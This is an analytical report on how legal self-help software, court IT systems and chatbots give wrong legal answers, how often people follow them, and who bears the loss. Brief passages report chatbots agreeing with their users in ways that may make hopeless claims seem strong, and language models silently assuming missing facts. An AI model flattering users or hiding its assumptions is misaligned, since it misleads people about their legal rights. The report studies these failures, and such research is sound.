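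A fair comparison would need many rulings. Suppose researchers take 50 decided cases and ask people who don't know the results to enter the facts that each judge found. The tool gives no answer in 20 and agrees with the judge in 24 of the other 30. Its answers are right 80% of the time, but it answers only 48% of all the cases correctly. Disputes that reach a tribunal are harder than most, so the 80% probably understates how well the tool does with ordinary jobs. If the tool classed self-employed people as employees in all six cases it got wrong, its rules would favour the tax authority.

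### Evidence missing from the file

A system with sound legal rules can also lead to a wrong decision if the judge can't see all the evidence. In 2025 the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* described a leaked internal report on the software that HMCTS uses to manage cases. Official answers to Parliament have since confirmed the central facts. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the courts minister, Sackman (2025), said that the bug could hide documents and other information in some civil, family and tribunal cases, that HMCTS identified it in 2023, and that the final repair came in January 2025. The Law Gazette reported that the problem began in 2020. According to the leaked report, senior technical staff had been giving warnings since 2019.

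Benefit appeals seem to have been the worst affected. HMCTS first looked at three months of them and identified 609 with possible problems. It examined 109 of these, found one with a "potentially significant impact", and decided no further checks were needed. Managers also chose not to tell judges and lawyers because they thought it would do more harm than good. The matter went further only because an employee made a whistleblowing complaint.

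In September 2025 Sackman told Parliament that there was no evidence that any case's outcome had been affected. A month later, in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*, Sackman (2025) reported that HMCTS had begun analysing about 700,000 cases. In a first sample of 455 cases that might have been affected, staff found one in which the judge confirmed that a missing document could have changed the result. HMCTS offered the parties a new hearing. In March 2026 Goodwin (2026) wrote to Parliament's Justice Committee about the same checks in *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*.

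Even at a rate of one case in 455, a crude estimate suggests that the missing document could have changed the appeals of about 27 people over five years. This assumes that if three months of benefit appeals produced 609 suspect cases, five years would have produced about 12,000. Because the sample contained only one such case, the number could be anywhere from one to about 150. The two reviews may also have identified suspect cases differently.

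Missing papers are easier to notice when somebody else has a copy. In child protection cases, local authorities send the court a full set of documents directly. Most people appealing a benefit decision have nobody to do this, and the advice website Benefits and Work argues that gaps in their files are therefore less likely to be noticed.

Even a representative cannot find information that is missing from the online case file. In a 2026 Upper Tribunal case, a woman had missed her hearing, and the judge thought her representative should have relied on the online file, but the date in question was not in it. The other side accepted that the hearing had been unfair and that the tribunal should set the decision aside.

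### Which checks find which faults

The cases involve several kinds of fault, and a check that finds one can easily miss another.

| Kind of fault | Example | Check most likely to find it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Form E left out debts | Work out some results by hand and compare them | Combinations nobody thought to enter |
| Missed boundary | The divorce portal accepted the anniversary | Try the last wrong date and the first right one | A misreading of the law that the tester shares |
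| Disputed law stated as settled | An employment tool that never declines to answer | Compare results with decided cases | Ordinary cases that never reach a judge |
| Outdated law | A help page still calling early divorces void after the 2024 ruling | Link each rule to its legal source and review it when the source changes | Rulings nobody reads |
| Missing evidence | Documents hidden from benefit appeals | Compare the file with what the parties sent | Papers the parties no longer have |

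The example of outdated law is invented, but it is based on an abrupt change in the law. In 2019 Sir James Munby, a former head of the High Court's family division, called *Butler* "plainly correct". A careful designer who relied on that view would have given wrong information from the day the High Court departed from it. The rules therefore need continuing maintenance, and they will probably go out of date if the operator pays only for the launch.

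Operators can also have someone check a random sample of finished files, but this works only for common faults. About 10% of the Form E cases from the faulty periods had a wrong total, so a reviewer who redid the sums in 30 of those cases, chosen at random, would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The divorce fault affected roughly one application in 800, so a sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of including an affected application. Three test applications with the dates in the earlier table would have found this fault before the portal switched to the new divorce law.

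Testers should keep those trial cases and run them again whenever anyone changes the software. A saved case with one debt would have caught the Form E fault when it came back in 2014.

A complaints channel can catch faults the designers never thought to test for, provided complaints reach somebody who can read the rules. It can't be the main safeguard, because people often don't recognise a wrong result. Matheson-Durrant did, but she spent time suspecting her own computer. Staff and judges need a channel as well. In both the divorce and missing evidence cases, HMCTS received a correct warning and responded too narrowly. The ministry handled Form E better once the minister heard about it, and began searching old files within a week of the first report. Any confirmed fault should start such a search automatically, without waiting for a minister or a second complaint.

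### Finding the people affected

A rule error is easier to fix than a human adviser's mistake because the software repeats it exactly. If an adviser sometimes miscounts a deadline, nobody can tell which clients got the wrong date without checking every file. With rule-based software, the operator can correct the rule, rerun it on everyone's saved answers, and list the people whose result changes.

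After correcting the deposit interview to account for weekends, the operator could write to every tenant whose deadline changed, starting with those who had already used the letter.

How much work it takes to find the affected cases depends on what the system recorded. The early divorces were easy to find because each case had a wedding date and an application date, so HMCTS only had to search for applications made on the first anniversary. For Form E, staff had to review tens of thousands of files. The hidden documents are harder still, because the software could hide a document in one case and show it in another, and a judge then has to decide whether the hidden document mattered.

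HMRC has made this kind of repair nearly impossible for its employment tool. To give users confidence, it collects no identifying details about them or the worker, so it couldn't write to people if it found a wrong rule. It also can't easily investigate odd patterns. Hirers got the result "self-employed" for workers they engaged directly 11,798 times in February 2020, 65,646 times in March and 3,058 times in May. One large organisation might have run the tool on its whole workforce, and a single misunderstood question could then have affected thousands of workers.

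A tool could keep its users anonymous and still let them find out about corrections. It could save each set of answers under a random reference number, along with the version of the rules that produced the result. Users could enter the number later to see whether a correction had changed their result, and those who wanted a warning could leave an email address. The fix is simpler for court forms. The court already has the person's name and address, so the interview only has to print its version number on the form.

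## Whether users notice wrong advice, and who bears the loss

Legal advisers and judges reviewed and approved the divorces that began a day early, so people with no legal training are unlikely to be good at noticing wrong advice. Experiments going back to the 1990s suggest the same. But hardly anyone has measured how often people follow wrong advice from a legal self-help tool about their own problems.

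### Planting wrong answers

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, and the easiest way is to plant wrong advice themselves. If 100 people each decide 20 deposit disputes with a tool's help, and the researchers plant wrong advice in five of the 20, the group sees 500 pieces of wrong advice and 1,500 correct ones.

| | Followed | Rejected | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
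| Wrong advice | 300 | 200 | Over-reliance: 60% |
| Correct advice | 1,200 | 300 | Under-reliance: 20% |

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, is the rejection of correct advice. A study that reports only how often people follow a tool can't distinguish the two. This group followed 75% of all the advice, but people choosing at random could match that rate, and they would follow 75% of the wrong advice too. The group instead followed 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which is a sign that it noticed some difference between them.

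Some people who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't always mean that the tool persuaded them. Researchers can account for this by asking for an answer before showing the advice. One formula that Campagner et al. (2026) list divides the number of times people switch to the tool's answer by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. If people had already chosen the wrong answer in 150 of the 300 cases above, they initially disagreed in 350 cases and switched in 150 of those, or 43%.

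A person who rejects misleading advice may still make a different error, as noted in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers. For example, a tenant could sensibly distrust a letter that demands $1,200 but then demand $900, which is also wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how wrong advice affects radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures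 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those radiologists could have checked the suggestion against the mammogram in front of them, but a tenant who doesn't know the law has little to check a deadline against. Of the last 40 suggestions, 30% were wrong, far more than most operators would tolerate. People might grow suspicious of a tool that fails that often and be even less alert to errors from one that fails once in a hundred uses.

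### Dijkstra's experiments with legal expert systems

In Jaap Dijkstra's *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), 71 people judged legal cases with help from an expert system, which is rule-based software that gives specialist advice. The system's advice was wrong, but 36 of the 71 agreed with it every time.

So 51% of participants never rejected the wrong advice. The over-reliance rate, which counts pieces of advice rather than people, must have been at least 51% if everyone judged the same number of cases. It could have been much higher, since someone who disagreed once may have agreed the rest of the time.

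Dijkstra explained the result with the Elaboration Likelihood Model from social psychology. According to this theory, people weigh an argument on its merits when they are willing and able to make the effort, and otherwise go by cues such as who is making it. The 36 who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. Explanations can't help users notice wrong advice if they don't read them properly.

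People sorted themselves into the two groups, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that low effort caused the agreement. People who found a case easy and already shared the system's mistaken view would also have had little reason to read on, and an explanation would probably not have helped them much.

Explanations may make people less careful. For *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga showed 84 people advice with the same arguments, supposedly from an expert system and from a human adviser. Participants thought the expert systems were more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. Designers often show the rules so that users can check them, but the format may make users think there is nothing difficult to check.

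*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019) reports an experiment in which 529 people played a decision game with an assistant that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations swayed only the players who said they knew very little about the task. Among players who claimed more familiarity, explanations led to automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Most people who use legal self-help probably belong in the first group, so a good explanation may well get them to act. That helps them only if the advice is right, and when a guided interview applies a wrong rule, its explanation will sound as confident as it would for a correct one.

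Researchers disagree about whether people lose trust in software once they see it fail. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system after seeing it make errors, and several influential later experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err relied more on human judgment. This disagreement may matter less for legal self-help, because people can lose trust over an error only if they recognise it. If a landlord pays money he didn't owe without objecting, the tenant who sent the demand letter never finds out that it was wrong.

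### Would people act on a language model's legal advice?

For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues asked people in the UK to read short legal questions about traffic, planning and property, each with a paragraph of advice written by either a specialist lawyer or ChatGPT-4o. In the first two experiments, each participant read 18 answers, nine from each source, and rated each answer from 1 to 9 on how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

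| | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. The difference was at most half a point on a nine-point scale, but it appeared again in the second experiment, which was preregistered. When people knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant.

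The second row is more worrying because it suggests that labels may not make people careful. People who knew that a language model had written the advice were at least as willing to act on it as people who didn't know. The label seems to have raised confidence in the lawyers instead.

A third experiment tested whether 110 people could tell lawyers' answers from the model's. The researchers used a score called the AUC, which here is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen answer from a lawyer as more lawyer-like than a randomly chosen answer from the model. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The participants averaged 0.59, only slightly better than chance.

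These experiments also didn't test whether people can recognise a legal mistake, which is a different skill from recognising a model's style. Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was accurate. If the model's answers were better than the lawyers', people were right to prefer them, and the results don't show over-reliance.

Some of the published answers suggest that accuracy did differ. In one question, the user's council had refused permission for a metal fence and told them to put up a plain timber one. The model advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits doesn't need planning permission, whatever its material or colour, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a person who followed the model could give up a fence they were entitled to build, and nothing would alert them to the loss. In another question,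 the user got the name of a traffic law wrong. The model repeated the wrong name, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. These are two examples from a model released in 2024, and newer models may well avoid both mistakes.

It isn't clear why people preferred the model's answers. They were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard readability measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complicated language for quality. They also point out that lawyers hedge because clients can sue them, while a model often sounds certain. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, similarly argues that persuasive, human-like text encourages even legal professionals to defer to it. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how the systems work and on incidents in court,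 not on measurements of how often lawyers defer.

All these ratings also come from paid volunteers reading about somebody else's problem. They risk nothing by saying they would feel confident, while a person who might lose their home could be more careful, or more desperate for a clear answer.

### The people most likely to get a wrong answer

The people who most need a legal tool may be the most likely to get wrong advice from it and the least able to notice. Lou and Shin (2026) make this argument about language models in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Researchers usually test a model on questions in which lawyers have already put the relevant facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. Self-represented people leave out facts, bury them in a long story, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In the mock-portal experiment that Toy-Cronin and colleagues designed, lay participants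 were worse than lawyers at reporting legally relevant details.

Models often don't ask for missing facts. Lou and Shin cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed a value for an omitted fact and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. A model that is wrong 5% of the time on a law school exam could therefore be wrong far more often when tenants leave out facts. Guided interviews partly avoid this problem because they ask for each fact they use, but users can still answer wrongly, as the lodger who called himself a tenant did.

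Lou and Shin didn't test any users, so the second half of the argument, that these users are also the worst at catching errors, is an inference. The radiologists give it some support, since wrong suggestions misled the least experienced most often, and a self-represented person on their first case has less experience than any of them.

### Making people think before they accept

If people follow wrong advice because they don't stop to think, a tool could make them think before it gives its advice. The trainee teachers in the 2026 experiment were less influenced by misleading AI advice when they had to judge a classroom scenario themselves before seeing the advice. Early advice may shape both how a person understands the problem and how they answer, by drawing their attention to some facts and away from others.

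Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is the best way to find out whether the advice changed their minds, but it also seems to make them more resistant to bad advice. Experiments that do this probably understate over-reliance on an ordinary guided interview, which doesn't ask users what they think the answer is.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using decisions about food. Making people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An operator who chose between designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to pick the one that left users most exposed to wrong advice.

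Asking users to decide before they see the software's answer may not work well for legal questions. Trainee teachers know something about classrooms, but a tenant asked to name a deadline can only guess. She would have no good reason to trust her guess over the software's answer, and if she did, she would usually be wrong.

The tenant knows more about her own facts than the software does, so a legal tool could pause to have her check them. Before printing the deposit letter, it could show her the sentence "My landlord has not sent me a list of deductions" and ask her to search her email and texts for anything about the oven, the carpet or cleaning. That might have caught her input error. It would not catch a wrong rule in the software, which only the operator can reasonably be expected to find.

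### How much harm a wrong answer does

The expected harm from a tool is its error rate times the share of wrong advice that users follow times the loss they suffer from each mistake. A more accurate tool can therefore do more harm than a less accurate one if users trust it more.

Suppose Tool A is wrong 5% of the time and its users follow 80% of its advice, right or wrong. Tool B is wrong 10% of the time and its users follow 30% of its advice. A person loses $1,000 by acting on wrong advice and gains $200 by acting on correct advice.

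| Per 1,000 users | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow wrong advice | 40 people, who lose $40,000 | 30 people, who lose $30,000 |
| Follow correct advice | 760 people, who gain $152,000 | 270 people, who gain $54,000 |
| Ignore correct advice | 190 people, who miss $38,000 | 630 people, who miss $126,000 |
| Gains minus losses | $112,000 | $24,000 |

Tool A does a third more harm than Tool B, even though it makes half as many mistakes. Tool A is still much better, because most of Tool B's users ignore advice that would have helped them. An evaluator who counted only the people harmed would choose Tool B.

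Tool B becomes the better tool once a mistake costs more than 49 times what correct advice is worth, which is $9,800 here. Losing a home could easily cost that much. Tool B does less harm above that threshold only because fewer people follow its advice. But at $9,800 each tool already leaves its users $240,000 worse off in total, so the sensible choice is to offer neither.

The same arithmetic shows why general warnings are a weak remedy. Suppose a notice on Tool A's first screen led users to follow 60% of its advice instead of 80%, again regardless of whether the advice was right. The number following wrong advice would fall from 40 to 30, but the number following correct advice would also fall, from 760 to 570, and the net gain would drop from $112,000 to $84,000. If users instead learned to catch half of the wrong advice they now follow, while still following 80% of the correct advice,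 the net gain would rise to $132,000. A warning is more useful if it makes people doubt mainly the advice that is wrong, for instance by appearing only on questions where the tool often fails.

A net total also hides who gains and who loses. Tool A's $112,000 is what remains after 760 people each gain $200 and 40 people each lose $1,000. None of the 40 agreed to lose money so that the others could gain, and whether this is acceptable depends a good deal on whether anyone compensates them.

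### How little anyone has measured in real use

Nobody appears to have published an over-reliance rate for a deployed legal self-help tool. The experiments above used invented cases, planted advice, or professions other than law.

The closest evidence from real use concerns officials. Groothuis (2006) checked files from two Dutch benefit systems against the law in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*. One system helped civil servants in a municipality decide claims for general assistance. Thirty randomly chosen decisions from 1999 contained 25 errors.

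| How far the software supported the task | Errors in content | Errors in wording | Errors in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Not at all | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the errors came from tasks that the software supported only partly. For example, it drafted the text for a sanction against a claimant but didn't help the civil servants with the next step, considering the claimant's circumstances. They skipped that step, although the law required it. Researchers can't detect this kind of over-reliance by planting wrong answers, because the software's output was incomplete rather than false. A tenant using a guided interview could make a similar mistake by assuming that anything the questions don't cover doesn't matter.

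The table doesn't prove that partial support caused the errors. It doesn't give the number of tasks of each kind, and 30 files from one municipality are a small sample. Groothuis also didn't compare these files with decisions civil servants made without the software.

The other system calculated housing assistance and handled 75% of applications without human involvement. Groothuis found no errors of content in 200 decisions, so the true error rate was probably no higher than about 1.5%. But the ministry made over a million such decisions that year, so even a 1.5% rate would have meant some 15,000 wrong ones. In 16 of the 200, the letter didn't give proper reasons because the standard paragraphs left out steps in the reasoning. Someone who got one of those letters would have struggled to spot a mistake.

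More than a decade later, Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, still found a "remarkable dearth of research" on automated decisions by Dutch agencies, although the agencies had been making such decisions for decades. They note that specialists can trace how a rule-based system reached its result, but a complex system may look like a black box to lay users.

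This gap exists partly because it would be unethical to plant wrong advice in a live service, where users could lose their deposits. Operators could instead study the mistakes their systems already contain. When an operator finds a rule error and lists the people affected, it could also check how many of them sent the resulting letter, how many noticed the problem, and how many learned of it from the other side. HMCTS could have done this with the 3,638 financial forms that showed a wrong total. Counting the settlements that relied on that total would have given the first real figure for over-reliance on official legal software.

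### Who pays for wrong advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer for wrong advice from its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, applied in time and sent a screenshot of the chat, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

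Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him wrong information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline said he could have found the right rule by following the chatbot's link. The tribunal said he had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded him $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

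That reasoning fits the experiments well. The tribunal didn't expect a customer to catch an error that most people would miss, and it put the loss on the party that could have prevented it. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt's case was easier than most. He was a paying customer, he could calculate his loss, and the correct rule was on the airline's website. Someone who loses a home after using a charity's free interview would have to prove what the law was, that the interview misstated it, and that a better answer would have saved the home. The charity would also point to its warning that the interview was not legal advice.

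People who rely on a government's software can be in an even weaker position. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, examined the automated guidance of US federal agencies in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) and later work. Their main example is the Interactive Tax Assistant, a guided interview run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. They found that such tools present complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple, and that the simplified version sometimes differs from the actual law. Yet the agencies generally don't consider themselves bound by the answers, and a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer has little protection against having to pay the tax, or even a penalty.

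The simplified answer can also deny a deduction that the law allows, and then the taxpayer pays too much and will probably never know. Blank and Osofsky argue that this falls hardest on people who can't afford an adviser. A richer taxpayer's accountant reads the formal rules, which offer more protection, and can argue for a favourable reading where the law is unclear.

Even before agencies had chatbots, Americans who relied on an agency's wrong advice could be left to bear the loss. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked a navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an outdated rule, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because wrong advice from officials can't entitle someone to public money that Congress hasn't authorized.

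Governments can choose to bear more of the loss from wrong advice. HMRC promises to stand by its employment status tool, so it bears at least some of the cost when one of the tool's rules is wrong. It is also the only party able to correct the rule. But the user still bears the cost of an input error, even when a badly worded question caused it.

Any of these claims also requires proof. Moffatt had his screenshot, but someone who uses a guided interview may keep only the finished letter, which contains the wrong result but not the questions and answers that led to it. If the operator stores nothing either, neither side can show whether the rule was wrong or the user answered a question wrongly, and the person who acted on the letter bears the loss.

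## Self-represented people who draft with generative AI

Someone who wants to sue no longer needs an official form or a guided interview, because a general-purpose chatbot will write the whole claim. No court or charity has to build the chatbot, and none can identify the people it answered wrongly, so researchers have to look for its effects in court records. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), the largest such study, found that many more people sued without a lawyer in US federal courts after ChatGPT's release, and that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints that looked AI-written. The rise in filings is well established, but the difference in dismissals may come largely from how the study compared cases.

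### More people suing without a lawyer

Cohen-Sasson used records of about 2.8 million federal civil cases from the financial years 2008 to 2025, leaving out prisoners' petitions. The study divides this period at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs | 11.33% | 16.94% |
| Same share, civil rights cases | 28.16% | 35.60% |
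| Same share, "other statutory" cases | 11.23% | 19.51% |
| Cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs, per quarter | 4,152 | 6,423 |
| Cases filed with a lawyer, per quarter | 31,654 | 30,637 |
| Yearly change in the overall self-represented share | +0.08 points | +3.0 points |

The share had been almost flat for years and then began to climb, without a sudden jump when ChatGPT came out. It reached 22.30% in the last quarter of the data, about eight points above the old trend. A tool that spread gradually could produce that pattern, but so could anything else that began around 2022 and kept growing. The rise remains after adjusting for court district, type of case and the pandemic, but these adjustments can't show that AI caused it.

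The increase was also uneven. Self-representation barely changed in intellectual property cases, and it fell by 2.3 points in social security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases. If chatbots were making every lawsuit easier to start, one would expect at least a small rise in these cases too. Cohen-Sasson suggests that technical subjects and high stakes may discourage people from suing without a lawyer.

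### Identifying complaints written with AI

Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI use in the text of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and did not ask the plaintiffs whether they had used it. The study covered 12,842 complaints that self-represented people had filed in civil rights and "other statutory" cases since the 2018 financial year. It scored each one on three features, because AI-generated text tends to have sentences of similar length, use certain words more often, and repeat itself less. The repetition score is the share of words that are different within a short moving window, so a stretch of 50 words with 40 different ones scores 0.8.

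The study ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people already wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the relevant figure is the increase in the flagged share, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a court template. Of the 2,317 such complaints whose cases had finished, 406 (17.5%) were flagged. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of complaints, but together they suggest that at least a fifth of the flagged plaintiffs may write that way without AI.

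Cohen-Sasson reports that the flagged share rose almost exactly in step with the number of ChatGPT users (rank correlation 0.94). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that grew steadily over the same 11 quarters would be highly correlated. How often the three features appear together is a better test. The share of complaints scoring high on all three rose from 2.08% to 8.31%. The later figure is 2.6 times the share expected by chance, compared with 1.3 times before ChatGPT, so the features probably have a common cause.

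The flag can't detect people who asked a chatbot for ideas and then wrote the complaint themselves. The unflagged group therefore also includes AI users, which makes any real difference between the groups harder to see.

Visible AI drafting also seems too rare to explain the whole rise in filings. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, which is 35% of the new total. But the share of complaints flagged for AI text rose by only 9.8 percentage points when complaints on court templates are included. Even if none of the plaintiffs behind that 9.8-point rise would have sued without AI, they would account for less than a third of the increase in filings, assuming that other types of case have a similar flagged share. The rest would have to come from AI use that leaves no trace in the text or from other causes.

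### More citations and more dismissals

| Complaints written without a template, after ChatGPT | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's name appears in the sample for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at an early stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
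| Plaintiff won, among cases with a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last three rows cover only finished cases, and the dismissals leave out settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped themselves.

More citations don't necessarily help a federal complaint, because it has to set out facts that make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at writing fluent legal prose but worse at giving a specific account of what happened to one person. The citation count also doesn't show whether the cited cases exist or support the claim.

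The win rates provide almost no evidence about AI. Plaintiffs won three of 47 judgments (6%) on flagged complaints and 28 of 333 (8%) on the others. With so few cases, the true rate for flagged complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%. Settlements also don't count as wins, although a settlement may be the best result many plaintiffs can hope for.

The difference in dismissals is based on far more cases and is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be between about 2 and 13 percentage points. Whether the two groups are comparable is a harder question.

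### Why the dismissal gap may be misleading

About a quarter of the cases filed after ChatGPT's release were still open, and cases that finish quickly are disproportionately dismissals. In a hypothetical court where AI makes no difference to results, suppose that of every 100 complaints, judges dismiss 40 in the first year and 10 in the second, while 20 end in other ways in the first year and 30 in the second. Judges eventually dismiss half of all complaints, but after one year the dismissal rate among finished cases is 67% (40 of 60).

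Now suppose that flagged complaints are mostly recent, because more people use AI each year.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filed two years ago | 100 | 300 |
| Filed one year ago | 300 | 100 |
| Finished so far | 280 | 360 |
| Dismissed so far | 170 | 190 |
| Dismissal rate among finished cases | 61% | 53% |

The result closely resembles the study's, even though AI has no effect in this hypothetical court. The numbers are invented, and the real difference in filing dates may be smaller. But the flagged share of complaints rose over time, so flagged complaints must be newer on average. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the results. A fairer test would compare the share of flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter that judges had dismissed a year later.

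Geography could distort the comparison as well. The study flagged 33.3% of complaints in the Tenth Circuit, one of the federal courts' regions, and 14.9% in the Ninth. If judges in the regions with more AI drafting also dismiss more cases of every kind, flagged complaints will be dismissed more often overall, even if they are no worse than other complaints from the same region.

Even a real gap in dismissal rates wouldn't prove that AI makes complaints worse. Writing a complaint used to take enough effort to deter some people with weak claims. Chatbots remove much of that effort, so the dismissal rate could rise even if AI improved every complaint. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may convince some people that hopeless claims are good. Cohen-Sasson raises both possibilities and concedes that the data can't distinguish between them.

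The number of wins can also rise while the success rate falls. If 5% of self-represented plaintiffs had won before ChatGPT and 4% afterwards, wins per quarter would still have risen from about 208 to 257 because more people sued. About 2,200 more people per quarter would have sued without winning. They would have spent months on their cases, and defendants would have had to respond to many of those cases.

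The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, and Cohen-Sasson rightly concludes that the surge isn't mainly among people who can't afford the fee. But poorer people are also suing in greater numbers. Applying those shares to the quarterly totals gives an increase from about 1,760 plaintiffs with waivers to about 2,310.

### Complaints on court templates

Among complaints filed on a standard court form, the flagged share rose by only 4.3 percentage points. Cohen-Sasson treats these complaints as a rough control group. If the flag were picking up a general change in how people write, the share should have risen about as much on the forms as in other complaints. The comparison is rough because a form's printed wording never changes and can hide signs of AI in the text a person adds.

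This evidence does not show that forms protect people from bad AI drafting. The study reports no dismissal rate for complaints written on templates, and its win rates do not suggest that templates help. Among unflagged complaints, plaintiffs who wrote freely won 8.4% of judgments. Including template users lowers the rate to 5.3%, so template users alone must have won less than 5.3%. The forms may not be at fault, since template users may have had weaker claims or been less able to argue them.

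The results for templates don't carry over to guided interviews either, because a template has no follow-up questions and no way to stop someone whose claim is out of time. Only a randomised trial could show whether a guided interview does better than a chatbot.

### Reports from Australia, Canada and the UK

Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people to judges in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court doesn't attribute the rise to AI. In a February 2026 speech, *Litigants in person and the Administration of Justice*, Chief Justice Mortimer (2026) gave a smaller count that left out cases before the full bench. That count rose from 247 in 2024 to 405 in 2025. The two sources also differ on how many open cases involved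 a self-represented person in December 2025 (552 and 367). The exact numbers are uncertain, but both counts rose by well over half.

Many attempted claims never reach a judge because court officials refuse the documents. They did so 80 times in 2023, 143 times in 2024 and 244 times in 2025, mostly because they considered the claims frivolous or an abuse of process. Mortimer's reasons for the growth in self-representation include legal costs, complicated statutes, the ease of filing and copying documents online, and generative AI. Mortimer thinks generative AI could also produce clearer documents and better summaries of the facts.

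The court says that cases where someone has no lawyer can generate two to three times as many hearings and orders as cases where everyone has one. The estimate comes from only 30 cases in three areas of law, all of which had gone to a final hearing. In migration cases, the sample showed no significant difference. Judges told Mortimer that people in migration cases make fewer applications during the case, so not having a lawyer doesn't always mean more work for the court. Mortimer adds that a case that seems to run smoothly may involve someone who can't engage with the court at all.

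Lawyers Weekly's *Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants* reports that the court has also opened its records to researchers at the University of New South Wales, who will interview self-represented people too. Asking them about their use of AI would measure it better than looking for tell-tale words.

Sadnan Khan, an Australian worker, relied heavily on AI to claim unfair dismissal against the supermarket chain ALDI, but hadn't worked there for the required six months. The Fair Work Commission, the country's employment tribunal, ordered Khan to pay A$1,230 towards ALDI's expenses. According to EconoTimes, the order was for continuing after a warning about the claim's prospects, not for using AI. A guided interview could have prevented the claim by starting with a question about how long Khan had worked there, and a correct one would have ended at that answer. A chatbot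 might include the same question, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

Since October 2026 the commission has required people to disclose how they used generative AI in their documents and to check that the material is accurate. Some people won't disclose it, but if enough do, the commission could compare the outcomes of their claims with those of other claims, without having to guess from the writing who used AI.

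*GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges find AI-assisted filings cleaner but longer, and say they have more to verify. These are impressions, and Mach notes that there isn't enough data to say how widespread the practice is. But they fit the American finding that documents can look more professional without making cases easier to decide.

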